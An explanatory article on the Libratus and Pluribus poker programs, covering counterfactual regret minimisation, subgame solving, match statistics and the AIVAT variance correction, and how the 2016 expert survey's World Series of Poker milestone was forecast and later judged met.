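# Libratus and Pluribus: superhuman poker as a milestone in AI forecasting and strategic play

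## Libratus and the problem of hidden cards

Libratus and Pluribus are programs that play no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Noam Brown, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, built both with his supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm. In January 2017 Libratus beat four leading specialists in the two-player game, and in 2019 Pluribus beat professionals at a six-player table. No program had beaten top professionals at either game before. The wins mattered outside poker because AI researchers had long treated hold'em as the main test of play in imperfect-information games, where players cannot see everything that matters, such as each other's cards. Programs had already beaten the best humans at checkers, chess and Go, but in those games both sides see the whole board.

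### Hold'em, and why search fails

"Heads-up" hold'em has only two players. Two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, put money in the pot at the start, and each player gets two private cards. Five shared cards then appear face up in three stages, first three cards, then one, then one more. The players bet in four rounds, one before the first stage and one after each stage. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the last bet) or raise, and "no-limit" means that a raise can be any size up to the player's whole stack of chips. If nobody folds, the player with the best five-card hand wins the pot.

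In the version of poker that Libratus played, both players start every hand with $20,000 and bet in whole dollars, which gives about $10^{161}$ decision points. Go has about $10^{170}$, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), an account of a rival poker program. So size was not what held poker programs back after computers had beaten the best Go players.

A chess program can search forward from the current position and ignore every other position the game might have reached. This shortcut fails in poker because some cards are hidden. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show why with a toy game called Coin Toss. Only the first player sees how a coin lands. She can sell the coin, which on average earns her 50 cents if it is heads and costs her 50 cents if it is tails. If she plays on instead, the second player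 guesses how the coin landed, and she loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong.

If the second player always guesses heads, she sells on heads, plays on with tails and averages 75 cents. If he always guesses tails, she averages 25 cents. His best policy is to guess tails three times in four, which holds her average to zero. If the two selling prices are swapped, so that tails sells for more, he should guess heads three times in four, even though the guessing part of the game hasn't changed. His best policy therefore depends on what she could have earned by selling, even though he only guesses when she chooses not to sell.

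This problem occurs throughout poker. The value of a large bet on the last round depends on how the opponent responds, and a sensible response depends on how often the bettor would have made the same bet with bad cards.

### Equilibrium, and where bluffing comes from

One way to handle hidden cards is to look for a strategy for the whole game that works against any opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Researchers measure how far a strategy falls short of equilibrium by its exploitability, which is how much more it would lose to a worst-case opponent than an equilibrium strategy would.

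A small example shows what equilibrium play looks like. Ferguson and Ferguson solve a general version of it in *The Endgame in Poker*. The pot holds 100 chips. The bettor has a sure winner half the time and a sure loser otherwise, and only he knows which. He may bet 100 chips or check. If he checks, the better hand takes the pot.

When the opponent faces a bet, she can risk 100 chips to win 200, the pot plus the bet. Calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. If the bettor bluffs less often than that, she should always fold, and if he bluffs more often, she should always call. Since he bets all his winners, he reaches one in three by bluffing with half of his losers. A bluff wins 100 when she folds and loses 100 when she calls, so she removes any profit from bluffing by calling half the time. With these strategies, neither player can gain by changing.

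He then wins an average of 150 chips with a winning hand (100 when she folds, 200 when she calls) and an average of zero with a losing hand. He holds each half the time, so he averages 75 overall. If he never bluffed, she would fold to every bet and he would average 50. If he bluffed with every losing hand, she would always call and he would again average 50.

The bluffs themselves earn nothing here, but they increase his profit by making her call his winning hands. He can calculate the right share of bluffs from the size of the pot and the bet, without reading her face. If he doubles the bet to 200, the correct share rises from one in three to two in five.

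### Learning by regret

Nobody can do this algebra for $10^{161}$ decision points. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, introduced the standard method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). CFR is a form of self-play, in which the program learns by playing against copies of itself rather than from human games. It repeats the following steps.

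1. Begin with random play, and with a regret total of zero for every action at every decision point.
2. Play through the game. At each decision point, work out what each available action would have returned, and the average return under the current strategy.
3. Add to each action's total its own return minus that average. The difference is the regret for not having chosen the action. Weight it by the chance that the cards and the other player would have brought the game to this point if the player had tried to get there. That "if" is the counterfactual part.
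4. In the next round of play, choose among the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. If none is positive, choose at random.
5. Repeat, millions or billions of times, and keep the average of all the strategies along the way.

Suppose that at some decision point folding returns 0, calling returns −100 and raising returns +40, and the current strategy picks each a third of the time. The average return is −20. The regrets are +20 for folding, −80 for calling and +60 for raising, so the next strategy folds a quarter of the time, raises three quarters of the time and never calls. In general, the new probability of action $a$ is $R^+(a) / \sum_b R^+(b)$, where $R^+(a)$ is the action's total regret, or zero if that total is negative.

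The average strategy matters, rather than the last one. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regret is below $\epsilon$, their average strategies form an equilibrium to within $2\epsilon$. The bound on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of repetitions, so four times the computing halves it.

Even so, CFR could handle only a simplified game. Zinkevich and colleagues applied it to a reduced form of limit hold'em, the variant with fixed bet sizes, and came very close to that reduced game's equilibrium. But a human opponent can make plays that the reduced game leaves out. Moravčík and colleagues cite tests of four no-limit hold'em programs that relied on simplified versions of the game. A fairly crude attack beat all four by more than 3,000 mbb per hand (thousandths of a big blind per hand, the usual measure of win rate in this research).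 Professionals consider 50 mbb per hand a sizable edge, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

### How Libratus worked

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes three modules. The first computes a blueprint, a coarse strategy for the whole game, before play begins. It works on a smaller game with fewer bet sizes, where a $101 bet counts as $100. It also groups similar hands. In the first two betting rounds every hand stays distinct, but in the third round 55 million possibilities go into 2.5 million groups, and in the fourth 2.4 billion go into 1.25 million. Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus* puts the smaller game at about $10^{12}$ decision points. A sampling version of CFR then solves this game. It visits clearly bad actions less and less often, which makes it about three times as fast.

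Libratus mostly played straight from the blueprint in the first two rounds. From the third round on, the second module took over, and Libratus used the blueprint only to estimate what each hand was worth. The second module performed search by building a much finer model of the rest of the hand, with no grouping of cards, and solving it during play. Brown and Sandholm call this subgame solving.

Brown and Sandholm call the obvious method unsafe. That method is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, infer what she probably holds, and solve from there. In Coin Toss, suppose the blueprint has the first player playing on with three quarters of her heads and half of her tails. A solver that trusts this will always guess heads, so she can play on only with tails and win every time she does.

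The safe method adds one choice at the top of the subgame. In the game being solved, the opponent is dealt a random hand and may either enter the subgame or take a fixed payoff, equal to the blueprint's estimate of what that hand is worth there. If the new strategy let some hand earn more than its fixed payoff, the opponent would enter with it. So the solver has to find a strategy that leaves her no better off than the blueprint did, apart from errors in the estimates, whatever hand she holds. Brown and Sandholm prove that if the estimates are off by at most $\Delta$, the exploitability of the result is at most $2\Delta$ above the lowest that any change within the subgames could achieve.

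Libratus added two refinements. The first took account of the opponent's earlier mistakes. Some hands, such as a seven and a two, are so poor that an opponent who still holds one must have made a mistake by not folding it. The solver can let the opponent do better with those hands, by up to the size of the mistake, to defend better against hands she is more likely to have. The second refinement was nesting, in which Libratus solved the rest of the hand again whenever the opponent bet an amount missing from the current model. The new solution included the exact amount, whereas older programs rounded it to the nearest size they had modeled. In a small test game, nesting cut exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mbb per hand.

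Brown and Sandholm tested how much safety mattered in practice by comparing the methods on three reduced poker games in which they could calculate exploitability exactly.

| Exploitability (mbb per hand) | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subgame solving | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving won the first comparison easily but did very badly in the second, while safe solving helped every time. Libratus nevertheless used the unsafe method once per hand, when it first reached the third betting round, because that method often works well and needs less preparation. Brown and Sandholm disclose this in a note to their paper. Sandholm therefore slightly overstates the subgame solver's safety when he calls it "totally safe" in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, since the guarantee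 covered most, but not all, of what the program did after the second round.

Libratus's strength also came from search. Against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, the raw blueprint lost by 8 ± 15 mbb per hand, a statistical draw. With full nested solving, Libratus won by 63 ± 28 mbb per hand.

The third module repaired the blueprint overnight. In the early rounds Libratus still rounded unfamiliar bets to sizes it already knew, and a good player could look for bets where the rounding hurt its play. After each day of the match, the module picked out the first-round bet sizes that the humans had used most and that were furthest from the sizes Libratus knew. A supercomputer then worked out proper responses to about three of them by morning. Poker programs that learned from opponents had usually aimed at exploitative play, which departs from equilibrium to profit from a particular person's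 mistakes but risks exploitation in return. Libratus mostly avoided this and used the humans' bets to find gaps in its own strategy, so the repairs generally worked against anyone. Some repairs did assume that the opponent would keep using a particular bet size, and Libratus applied those only while the opponent did so most of the time.

Spice (2017), in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*, reports that computing Libratus's strategy before the match took about 15 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour). Brown and Sandholm later counted 25 million for the whole project, but 13 million of those were for experiments and evaluation. The blueprint took about 6 million, and the other two modules took about 3 million each.

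### The match of January 2017

Libratus played at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh from January 11 to 30 against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the heads-up game. Betting sites offered odds of 4 or 5 to 1 against the program. The four played a total of 120,000 hands and shared a $200,000 purse. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest depended on how far he outperformed the worst of the four, so all of them had a reason to play well. They studied the program together throughout the match.

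To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers paired the players and dealt duplicate hands. The two members of each pair sat in separate rooms, and one received the cards that Libratus held against the other. A run of good cards therefore helped both sides equally. Some luck remained in how the hands played out, so the match had to be long.

Libratus finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead of its four professional opponents and beat each of them individually, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Brown and Sandholm put the margin at 147 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand, with 99.98% statistical significance. Over 120,000 hands, the chip total works out to about 14.7 chips per hand, or 0.147 of the 100-chip big blind. Press accounts that say "14.7 big blinds per game" are wrong by a factor of a hundred; the correct figure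 is 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands.

The significance figure treats the hands as independent draws from an unchanging contest, but both sides adapted as they played. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge this. Taken at face value, the figure implies a standard error of around 40 mbb per hand and a plausible range for the true margin of roughly 70 to 225. Even the lower end would be a comfortable win by professional standards.

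The score alone cannot show whether the overnight repairs improved Libratus's play. Spice and Allen (2017), in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*, report a lead of $459,154 after 49,240 hands, and quote Chou as saying that the program improved every day. That works out to a win rate of 93 mbb per hand up to then and 185 afterwards. But with this much noise, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, and it could also reflect tired opponents rather than better patches.

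The result looks stronger when compared with Claudico's in 2015. Claudico, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, finished $732,713 behind four professionals after 80,000 hands, a loss of about 91 mbb per hand. Spice and Watts (2015), in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*, described this as a statistical tie, which was technically defensible but rather generous to Claudico.

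DeepStack, from a team at the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, is harder to compare with Libratus. It played just before Libratus, in November and December 2016, and beat 33 professionals by 492 mbb per hand over 44,852 hands. It re-solved the game at every decision, using a neural network to estimate the value of later positions. Brown and Sandholm object that those professionals did not specialise in the heads-up game, and only 11 of them finished the requested 3,000 hands. Libratus therefore has the better claim to have beaten the best players, though DeepStack's margin was more than three times as large.

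### What a heads-up win left open

Sandholm said after the match that the best AI had overtaken the best humans at strategic reasoning with imperfect information. The match tested this in only one game, against four opponents, and beating them did not show that Libratus played close to equilibrium. Moravčík and colleagues warn that head-to-head results have repeatedly proved a poor guide to exploitability, and the full game is too large for anyone to calculate exploitability exactly. Libratus may have had serious weaknesses that four strong players did not find in 20 days. Outsiders could not easily look for them later, because Brown and Sandholm published only pseudocode. They withheld the program on the grounds that people play this game for money.

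The format was also narrow. Both stacks were reset to $20,000 after every hand. In a tournament such as the World Series of Poker, the event that expert surveys had asked about, stacks change from hand to hand and several players share a table. Researchers had chosen the two-player game partly because players at a full table can collude, and one player's blunders can let a mediocre rival win. The theory behind Libratus also depended on there being two players. With three or more, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can still lose on average, and the 2017 match did not test whether the same methods would work with more players.

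## Pluribus and the six-player game

After Libratus, Brown and Sandholm took on six-player no-limit hold'em, the most widely played form of poker. Brown had joined Facebook's AI research group by then, and Facebook and Carnegie Mellon worked on Pluribus together. The extra players make the game much larger and remove the main reason for seeking an equilibrium.

### What changes with a third player

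In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average. If the two players compute different equilibria, the strategies they play still form an equilibrium. Neither property holds with three or more players.

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm illustrate the coordination problem with the Lemonade Stand Game. Every player picks a point on a ring at the same time and wants to be as far as possible from the others. In equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, which they can achieve in infinitely many ways. On a clock face with three players, the first might work out the equilibrium at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and stand at 12. The second might choose the equilibrium at 1, 5 and 9 and stand at 1, and the third might choose 2, 6 and 10 and stand at 2. All three would then be within a sixth of the ring, even though each followed a valid equilibrium.

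The protection against losing also disappears with more than two players. At a three-player table, one player's mistake can cost both that player and a second player money, which the third player wins.

Equilibria are also much harder to find. Nobody knows a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm even for two-player games that are not zero-sum. Adding a dummy player, who makes no decisions and pays or collects the difference, turns any such game into a three-player zero-sum game, so three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard. According to Brown and Sandholm (2019), the best complete algorithm for more than two players can handle only a handful of strategies per player.

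Brown and Sandholm argue that no other definition of optimal play convincingly overcomes the shortcomings of Nash equilibrium in games like this, so instead of aiming for a solution, they set out to build a program that consistently beats people, including elite professionals. CFR still offers weaker guarantees with six players, such as learning to avoid actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. But the theory doesn't imply that the resulting strategy will beat anyone, so the case for Pluribus rests almost entirely on its match results.

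### A cheap blueprint

Like Libratus, Pluribus began with a blueprint that it learned by self-play. It used a Monte Carlo form of CFR, which samples hands instead of working through the entire game on every iteration. Each iteration updated the strategy of only one of the six players. The program simulated a hand, then reviewed that player's decisions and calculated what the other actions would have earned, taking into account any later decisions they would have led to. It controlled all six seats, so it could calculate how the other players would have responded. It then used the regret totals to update the player's strategy in the usual way.

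Early repetitions are nearly random, and in ordinary CFR their influence fades slowly. Pluribus therefore weighted each repetition in proportion to its number during the first part of the run. After 1,000 repetitions, the first one has about 0.0002% of the total weight, instead of the 0.1% it would have if all counted equally. Brown and Sandholm suspect that this made learning about three times as fast.

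The blueprint was very coarse. In the last betting round it sorted hands into only 200 groups, compared with Libratus's 1.25 million. It considered between one and 14 raise sizes at each decision. Brown and Sandholm picked these sizes by hand after seeing which ones earlier versions tended to use.

Pluribus's blueprint strategy used no human games, so its play is a useful check on poker lore. During self-play, Pluribus at first tried "limping" (just calling the big blind in the first round) and gradually stopped except in the small blind's seat, as professionals recommend. But it made far more "donk bets" than professionals do, opening the betting in a new round after merely calling in the previous one.

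### Searching a few moves ahead

Pluribus generally followed the blueprint in the first betting round and used search from the second round on. Libratus had always solved its subgames to the end of the hand. With several players still in, that takes too much computing in the second round, so Pluribus, like chess programs, had to stop early and estimate what each stopping point was worth.

Hidden information makes such estimates unreliable. Brown and Sandholm's example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses secretly and the second then responds. Suppose the first player looks one move ahead and assumes that the second will play each option a third of the time, which is the equilibrium. Rock, paper and scissors are then each worth zero on average, so the search could choose rock every time. An opponent who noticed would switch to paper and always win. The value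 of a stopping point therefore depends on the strategy the searching player used to reach it.

Pluribus allows for such switches. At each stopping point, every remaining player, including Pluribus, chooses among four ways of playing the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the others are versions of it that fold more, call more or raise more. To make the folding version, Pluribus multiplies the blueprint's probability of folding by five at every decision, then rescales so the probabilities add up to one. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%, the folding version folds about 56%, calls 33% and raises 11%.

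The program treats this choice as one more move in the game and solves the whole subgame with CFR. Lopsided strategies do badly because opponents in the model can switch to whichever continuation best exploits them. Four continuations only crudely approximate what a real opponent might do, but Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, estimate that stopping early cut the computing and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

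Before acting, Pluribus also computes what it would do with every hand it could hold, out of 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. As in the bluffing example, how much a bet earns with a strong hand depends on how often Pluribus would make the same bet with weaker cards. So it balances its strategy across all the hands, then plays the one it has.

The calculation also needs odds on the opponents' cards, which Pluribus gets by assuming that the others have played as it would have. This is called "unsafe" search, and it has no guarantee even with two players. Brown and Sandholm chose it because it tends to do better in practice and ran about four times as fast in this game. Pluribus limits the risk by always solving again from the start of the current betting round, which allows for opponents having changed strategy earlier in that round.

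### The cost

Pluribus computed its blueprint in eight days on a single 64-core server, using 12,400 core hours, or about $144 at cloud prices. In live play it ran on 28 cores. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) reports about 15 million core hours and 1,400 cores for Libratus. That is about 1,200 times as many core hours as Pluribus used, but the ratio is closer to 500 when comparing only the two blueprints. Pluribus also played with stacks half as deep, at 100 big blinds instead of 200, which leaves less room for betting.

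Even so, the saving is huge for a game with three times as many players. Brown credits the search, which he says contributes so much that the blueprint does not have to be especially good (forum answers collected by gwern in the discussion thread *Pluribus*).

### The two experiments

In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. They came from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker, including all four of Libratus's opponents. The professionals knew which player was Pluribus, and everyone kept the same alias throughout, so they could track one another's habits. They shared $50,000, each earning between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand depending on results.

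In the second experiment, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias, who holds four World Poker Tour titles, and Chris Ferguson, who won the World Series of Poker Main Event in 2000, each played 5,000 hands. Each received $2,000, and whichever of them did better received another $2,000.

| Experiment | Hands | Pluribus's win rate (mbb per hand) | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
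|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| Five copies, one professional (both players) | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
| Against Elias | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| Against Ferguson | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |

All these win rates include a correction for luck. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this good if Pluribus had no real edge.

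The format with five professionals tested whether Pluribus could win money from strong human players. In the other format, Elias and Ferguson each played against five copies of Pluribus and looked for any strategy that beat its own, but neither found one. This second format is close to a direct test of equilibrium.

Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best six-player cash-game player in the world, later played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Facebook AI (2019) reports that he lost by 5 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 10, which is statistically a draw. The three players' average loss was still 23 mbb per hand, with a standard error that works out to about 10. The overall finding therefore still holds, but Loeliger's result is not good evidence that Pluribus was better than him.

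### Correcting for luck

Professionals often lose money over 10,000 hands through bad luck alone. To get a usable result from so few hands, Brown and Sandholm used AIVAT, which Burch and colleagues introduced in *AIVAT* (2016). The method removes luck wherever the probabilities are known, both in the deal of the cards and in Pluribus's own random choices.

Suppose Pluribus bets half the time and checks half the time in some situation, and a rough estimate values betting at 50 chips and checking at 30. The average is 40. If Pluribus happens to bet, AIVAT subtracts 10 chips from the final result, and if it checks, AIVAT adds 10. In general, the corrected result is

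$$\text{actual result} - \tilde v(a^*) + \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\tilde v(a),$$

where $a^*$ is the action taken, $\sigma(a)$ is the probability of each action and $\tilde v(a)$ is its estimated value. The corrections average out to zero even when the estimates are poor, so they do not favour either side. Good estimates remove more of the noise.

AIVAT makes the same correction for the cards. It also averages over the other hands Pluribus could have held, since opponents who cannot see its cards would have acted the same way. Together, these adjustments cut the variance about ninefold. AIVAT cannot correct for the humans' choices, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

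The correction matters here because Pluribus lost chips to the five professionals. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives the raw result from the published hands as −70 mbb per hand (standard error 88), a loss of about 70,000 chips over the 10,000 hands. Facebook AI's statement that Pluribus would have made about $1,000 an hour, at a dollar a chip, therefore describes its corrected winnings. So must Brown's remark, in Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, that the program "was making a lot of money" against humans.

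The raw figure doesn't refute the result, because with so much noise it is compatible with a true edge of 48, and AIVAT exists for such cases. But the finding depends on the correction being sound. Kim and Sandholm show how someone could abuse it. By tuning the value estimates after seeing the hands, they made every player in the experiment come out as a highly significant winner, and then as a highly significant loser. The safeguard is to fix the estimates before looking at the data. Kim and Sandholm say that the 2019 results were correct and that they know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule.

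However, Sandholm co-wrote both papers, and outsiders cannot repeat the full correction without Pluribus's action probabilities. Kim and Sandholm's best estimate without those probabilities is −22 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 75, which is too large for the result to be conclusive.

### How far "superhuman" holds

Facebook AI uses "superhuman" to mean beating humans, including elite professionals, in the long run. The main experiment only just supports this. Its 95% range is about −1 to 97 mbb per hand, and a two-tailed test would have given a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The result is also sensitive to a few hands. The professionals played 13 more hands than planned, and including them would raise the win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb per hand. Pooling the main experiment with the second gives a p-value of about 0.002, so luck is unlikely to explain both results.

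A profit at a mixed table shows that Pluribus played better than its opponents did on average, but not that it beat each of them. The professional who played the most hands finished 142 mbb per hand ahead after a modest correction for luck, with a standard error of 86. Brown and Sandholm rightly warn that such figures are too noisy to support conclusions about individuals, so nobody can tell whether Pluribus was the best player at the table.

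Every player started every hand with 10,000 chips, or 100 big blinds. Brown and Sandholm reset the stacks so that they could treat each hand as a separate sample, and they point out that this amount is the standard buy-in. That justifies the choice for cash games, but the experiments did not test the short and uneven stacks of a tournament.

Pluribus also used a fixed strategy that did not adapt to its opponents. Brown and Sandholm give two reasons: trying to exploit opponents leaves a player open to being exploited in return, and existing methods need too many hands to learn an opponent's habits. As a result, Pluribus may win less from weak players than a skilled human would.

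Opponents can also study a fixed strategy for weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm note that human players learned to beat programs in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 after losing at first. According to a press report that gwern quotes, Elias found weaknesses in an earlier version of Pluribus, which bluffed too often. The researchers then modified and retrained it, and Elias could find no more.

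Brown answers that Pluribus's results did not decline over the 10,000 hands and that the professionals did not expect to find weaknesses with more time. The first point is weak evidence. The difference in win rate between the first and second halves of the hands has a standard error of about 50 mbb per hand, so a substantial decline could easily go unnoticed. The professionals may not all have agreed with the second point. A commenter in gwern's thread reports that one participant thought the program had definite holes, though this is second-hand and nobody showed that they could profit from them.

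The experiments did not test alliances. The organisers told the professionals not to collude, and the copies of Pluribus had no information about who their opponents were, so they could not team up deliberately. Facebook AI acknowledges that poker leaves little room for communication or collusion, and that self-play can fail even in very simple coordination games. Pluribus did show that self-play and search can work well with six competing players despite the missing theory. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that this had not been clear beforehand.

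### What the researchers released

Brown and Sandholm published the hands from the main experiment and detailed pseudocode, but not the program. As with Libratus, they said they withheld it because people play the game for money. Brown added that six-player no-limit hold'em is very popular, whereas hardly anyone still plays heads-up limit hold'em professionally. Sandholm's companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, hold exclusive licences to the earlier laboratory code that makes up most of Pluribus. The paper discloses this as a competing interest, not as a reason for withholding the program.

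## The World Series of Poker question in expert surveys

In May and June 2016, about seven months before Libratus's match, a team of researchers asked machine learning experts when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. One was to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Pluribus came out close to the date the experts gave. This looks like a success for expert forecasting, though how much of one depends on how one pools their answers, what counts as meeting the milestone, and how they did on the other tasks.

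### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 responded. The main question was when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the pooled answer was a 50% chance within 45 years. Nobody could check that forecast soon, but respondents expected machines to reach 20 of the 32 narrower milestones within a decade, which would give an early indication of how reliable the experts were.

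The poker item read, in full, "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker." Each respondent saw only a few of the milestones, and 37 answered this one. The team asked when the task would be "feasible". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account by the research project that ran the survey, defines a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

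The question came in two formats. Some people gave the number of years until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The answers should agree because both formats measure the same beliefs, but across the survey they often didn't. People who gave probabilities for fixed dates tended to sound more pessimistic.

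The poker answers show the same gap. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecasting AI Progress* that the 20 people who named years gave medians of 1 year for a 10% chance, 3 years for 50% and 5.5 years for 90%. The other 17 gave probabilities, with medians of 70% within 10 years, 90% within 20 and 99% within 50. So the typical person in the first group was 90% sure that AI would reach the milestone by late 2021, while the typical person in the second was only 70% sure that it would do so by mid-2026.

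### Three dates from one set of answers

The simplest summary is the median of 3 years, or about June 2019, but it leaves out the 17 people who answered in the other format.

To include everyone, Grace and her co-authors fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gave an estimated probability for every future date. They then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 3.6 years, around the start of 2020.

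Zhang and colleagues later pooled the same answers differently. Each person's curve has two parameters, one for shape and one for scale. They took the median of each parameter across all respondents and drew a single curve from the two medians. That curve reached 50% in mid-2021. They preferred this method because extreme answers affect it less, and because earlier research had found it produced more accurate forecasts.

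| Method | Date of 50% chance | Compared with Pluribus (July 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the 20 people who named years | About June 2019 | About a month early |
| Average of everyone's curves | About January 2020 | About six months late |
| One curve from the median parameters | Mid-2021 | About two years late |

Pluribus was announced 3.1 years after the survey, so the forecast was off by anything from a month to two years, depending on how it is calculated. The near-perfect match in the first row should be given little weight, because it comes from 20 people whose answers ran from 0 to 15 years, with the middle half between 2 and 5. The same group's 10% and 90% dates span mid-2017 to late 2021, so Pluribus could have appeared two years earlier or later and still fallen inside the range. The experts had roughly the right period in mind.

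The definition of "feasible" makes the comparison even less precise. A task counts as feasible once a lab could build a system for it in under a year, even if no lab has started. Poker may therefore have become feasible in 2018 or earlier, which would make all three dates somewhat late. Computing power was hardly the obstacle, since Pluribus cost so little to build. Labs lacked the method, and nobody can say when a lab that tried would have needed less than a year to find it. In their own survey in late 2019, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking when each milestone would be "achieved and made public". They left poker out because they considered that milestone already achieved.

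Betting odds offer a rough comparison. Just before Libratus's two-player match in January 2017, the odds were 4 or 5 to 1 against it, which implies a 17 to 20% chance of winning, ignoring the bookmakers' margin. The surveyed researchers had given only a 10% chance of meeting the poker milestone by mid-2017, so they weren't expecting an immediate breakthrough either.

### Whether Pluribus met the milestone

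Most people who have graded the survey say that Pluribus met the poker milestone. Zhang and colleagues count it as met in July 2019, as does Levermore (2023) in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander had three judges assess the survey's milestones, and all three agreed that Pluribus had met this one.

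Pluribus never played in the World Series, which differs from its experiments in several ways. The Series is a festival of many tournaments, some of them in variants of poker that Pluribus could not play, such as Omaha and seven-card stud. This difference matters least, because people usually take winning the World Series to mean winning its best-known tournament, the Main Event, which is no-limit hold'em.

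The Main Event's format is a more serious problem. Its tables seat more than six players, and stacks grow and shrink during the tournament, whereas Pluribus's experiments reset them after every hand. The field also includes many amateurs, and a fixed strategy like Pluribus's may win less from them than a good professional would.

The tournament is also played in person, so a program would need someone to handle its cards and chips, and it would learn nothing from opponents' faces or gestures. But the survey item covers only the standard of play, so a program shouldn't fail it for needing that help.

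Luck makes the wording harder to apply. If 10,000 people enter the Main Event, an average entrant has a 0.01% chance of winning. Someone ten times as likely to win still has only a 0.1% chance, and would need to enter about 700 times to have an even chance of winning at least once. No human plays "well enough to win" if the phrase means being likely to win, but if it means having some chance, a mediocre program would have qualified in 2016. At least one respondent answered zero years.

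The sensible reading, between these extremes, is that the program should play about as well as the people who win. Pluribus comes close to showing this. It beat a group of elite professionals on average, and Chris Ferguson, a former Main Event champion, lost to five copies of it, though by a margin that could easily be luck. The definition of "feasible" makes up for much of what Pluribus didn't show, because it required only that a lab be able to build a tournament program within a year. Brown and Sandholm had gone from two players to six in about two and a half years, and adding a few more seats and uneven stacks looks like a smaller step. The graders' verdict is therefore reasonable, but it involves a judgement about a program that nobody had built.

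The forecasting site Metaculus has a stricter question, *When will a robot poker player win a significant live (not online) competition?* (2019), which opened four months before Pluribus's announcement. In October 2025 the estimate from its 81 forecasters was March 2030, more than ten years after most graders consider the survey milestone met. The two dates are compatible because a live win would also require a robot, an organiser willing to let it play, someone who wanted to enter it and a good deal of luck.

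### Forecasting something that had already happened

In summer 2022 Katja Grace, who had led the 2016 survey, repeated it with the same wording and again approached authors from the two conferences. About 740 people took part, 45 of whom had also answered in 2016. To keep the surveys comparable, she included milestones that AI had already reached, such as poker. Three years after Pluribus, the median respondent expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027.

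One explanation is that respondents had not heard of Pluribus. Most machine learning researchers do not work on games and may have missed a poker result from three years earlier. But respondents made similar mistakes on other questions. Alexander dates AI's ability to write simple algorithms in Python to 2021, and the 2022 respondents put it in 2025. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for that mistake, since machine learning researchers write code as part of their work.

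Another possibility is that respondents took the question literally. No program had won the World Series, so someone skimming the question might have thought it was still open, especially in a survey about the future. A few people answered zero, but others may have assumed they had misunderstood the question.

Alexander tested whether such trick questions explain the poor forecasts by looking at five milestones that were still open when people answered. His judges decided that ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed, met all five. The right answer was therefore about three months, but the respondents' median forecasts were 5, 4, 5, 10 and 9 years. Respondents were no better at recognising that a milestone was about to be met than that it had already been met.

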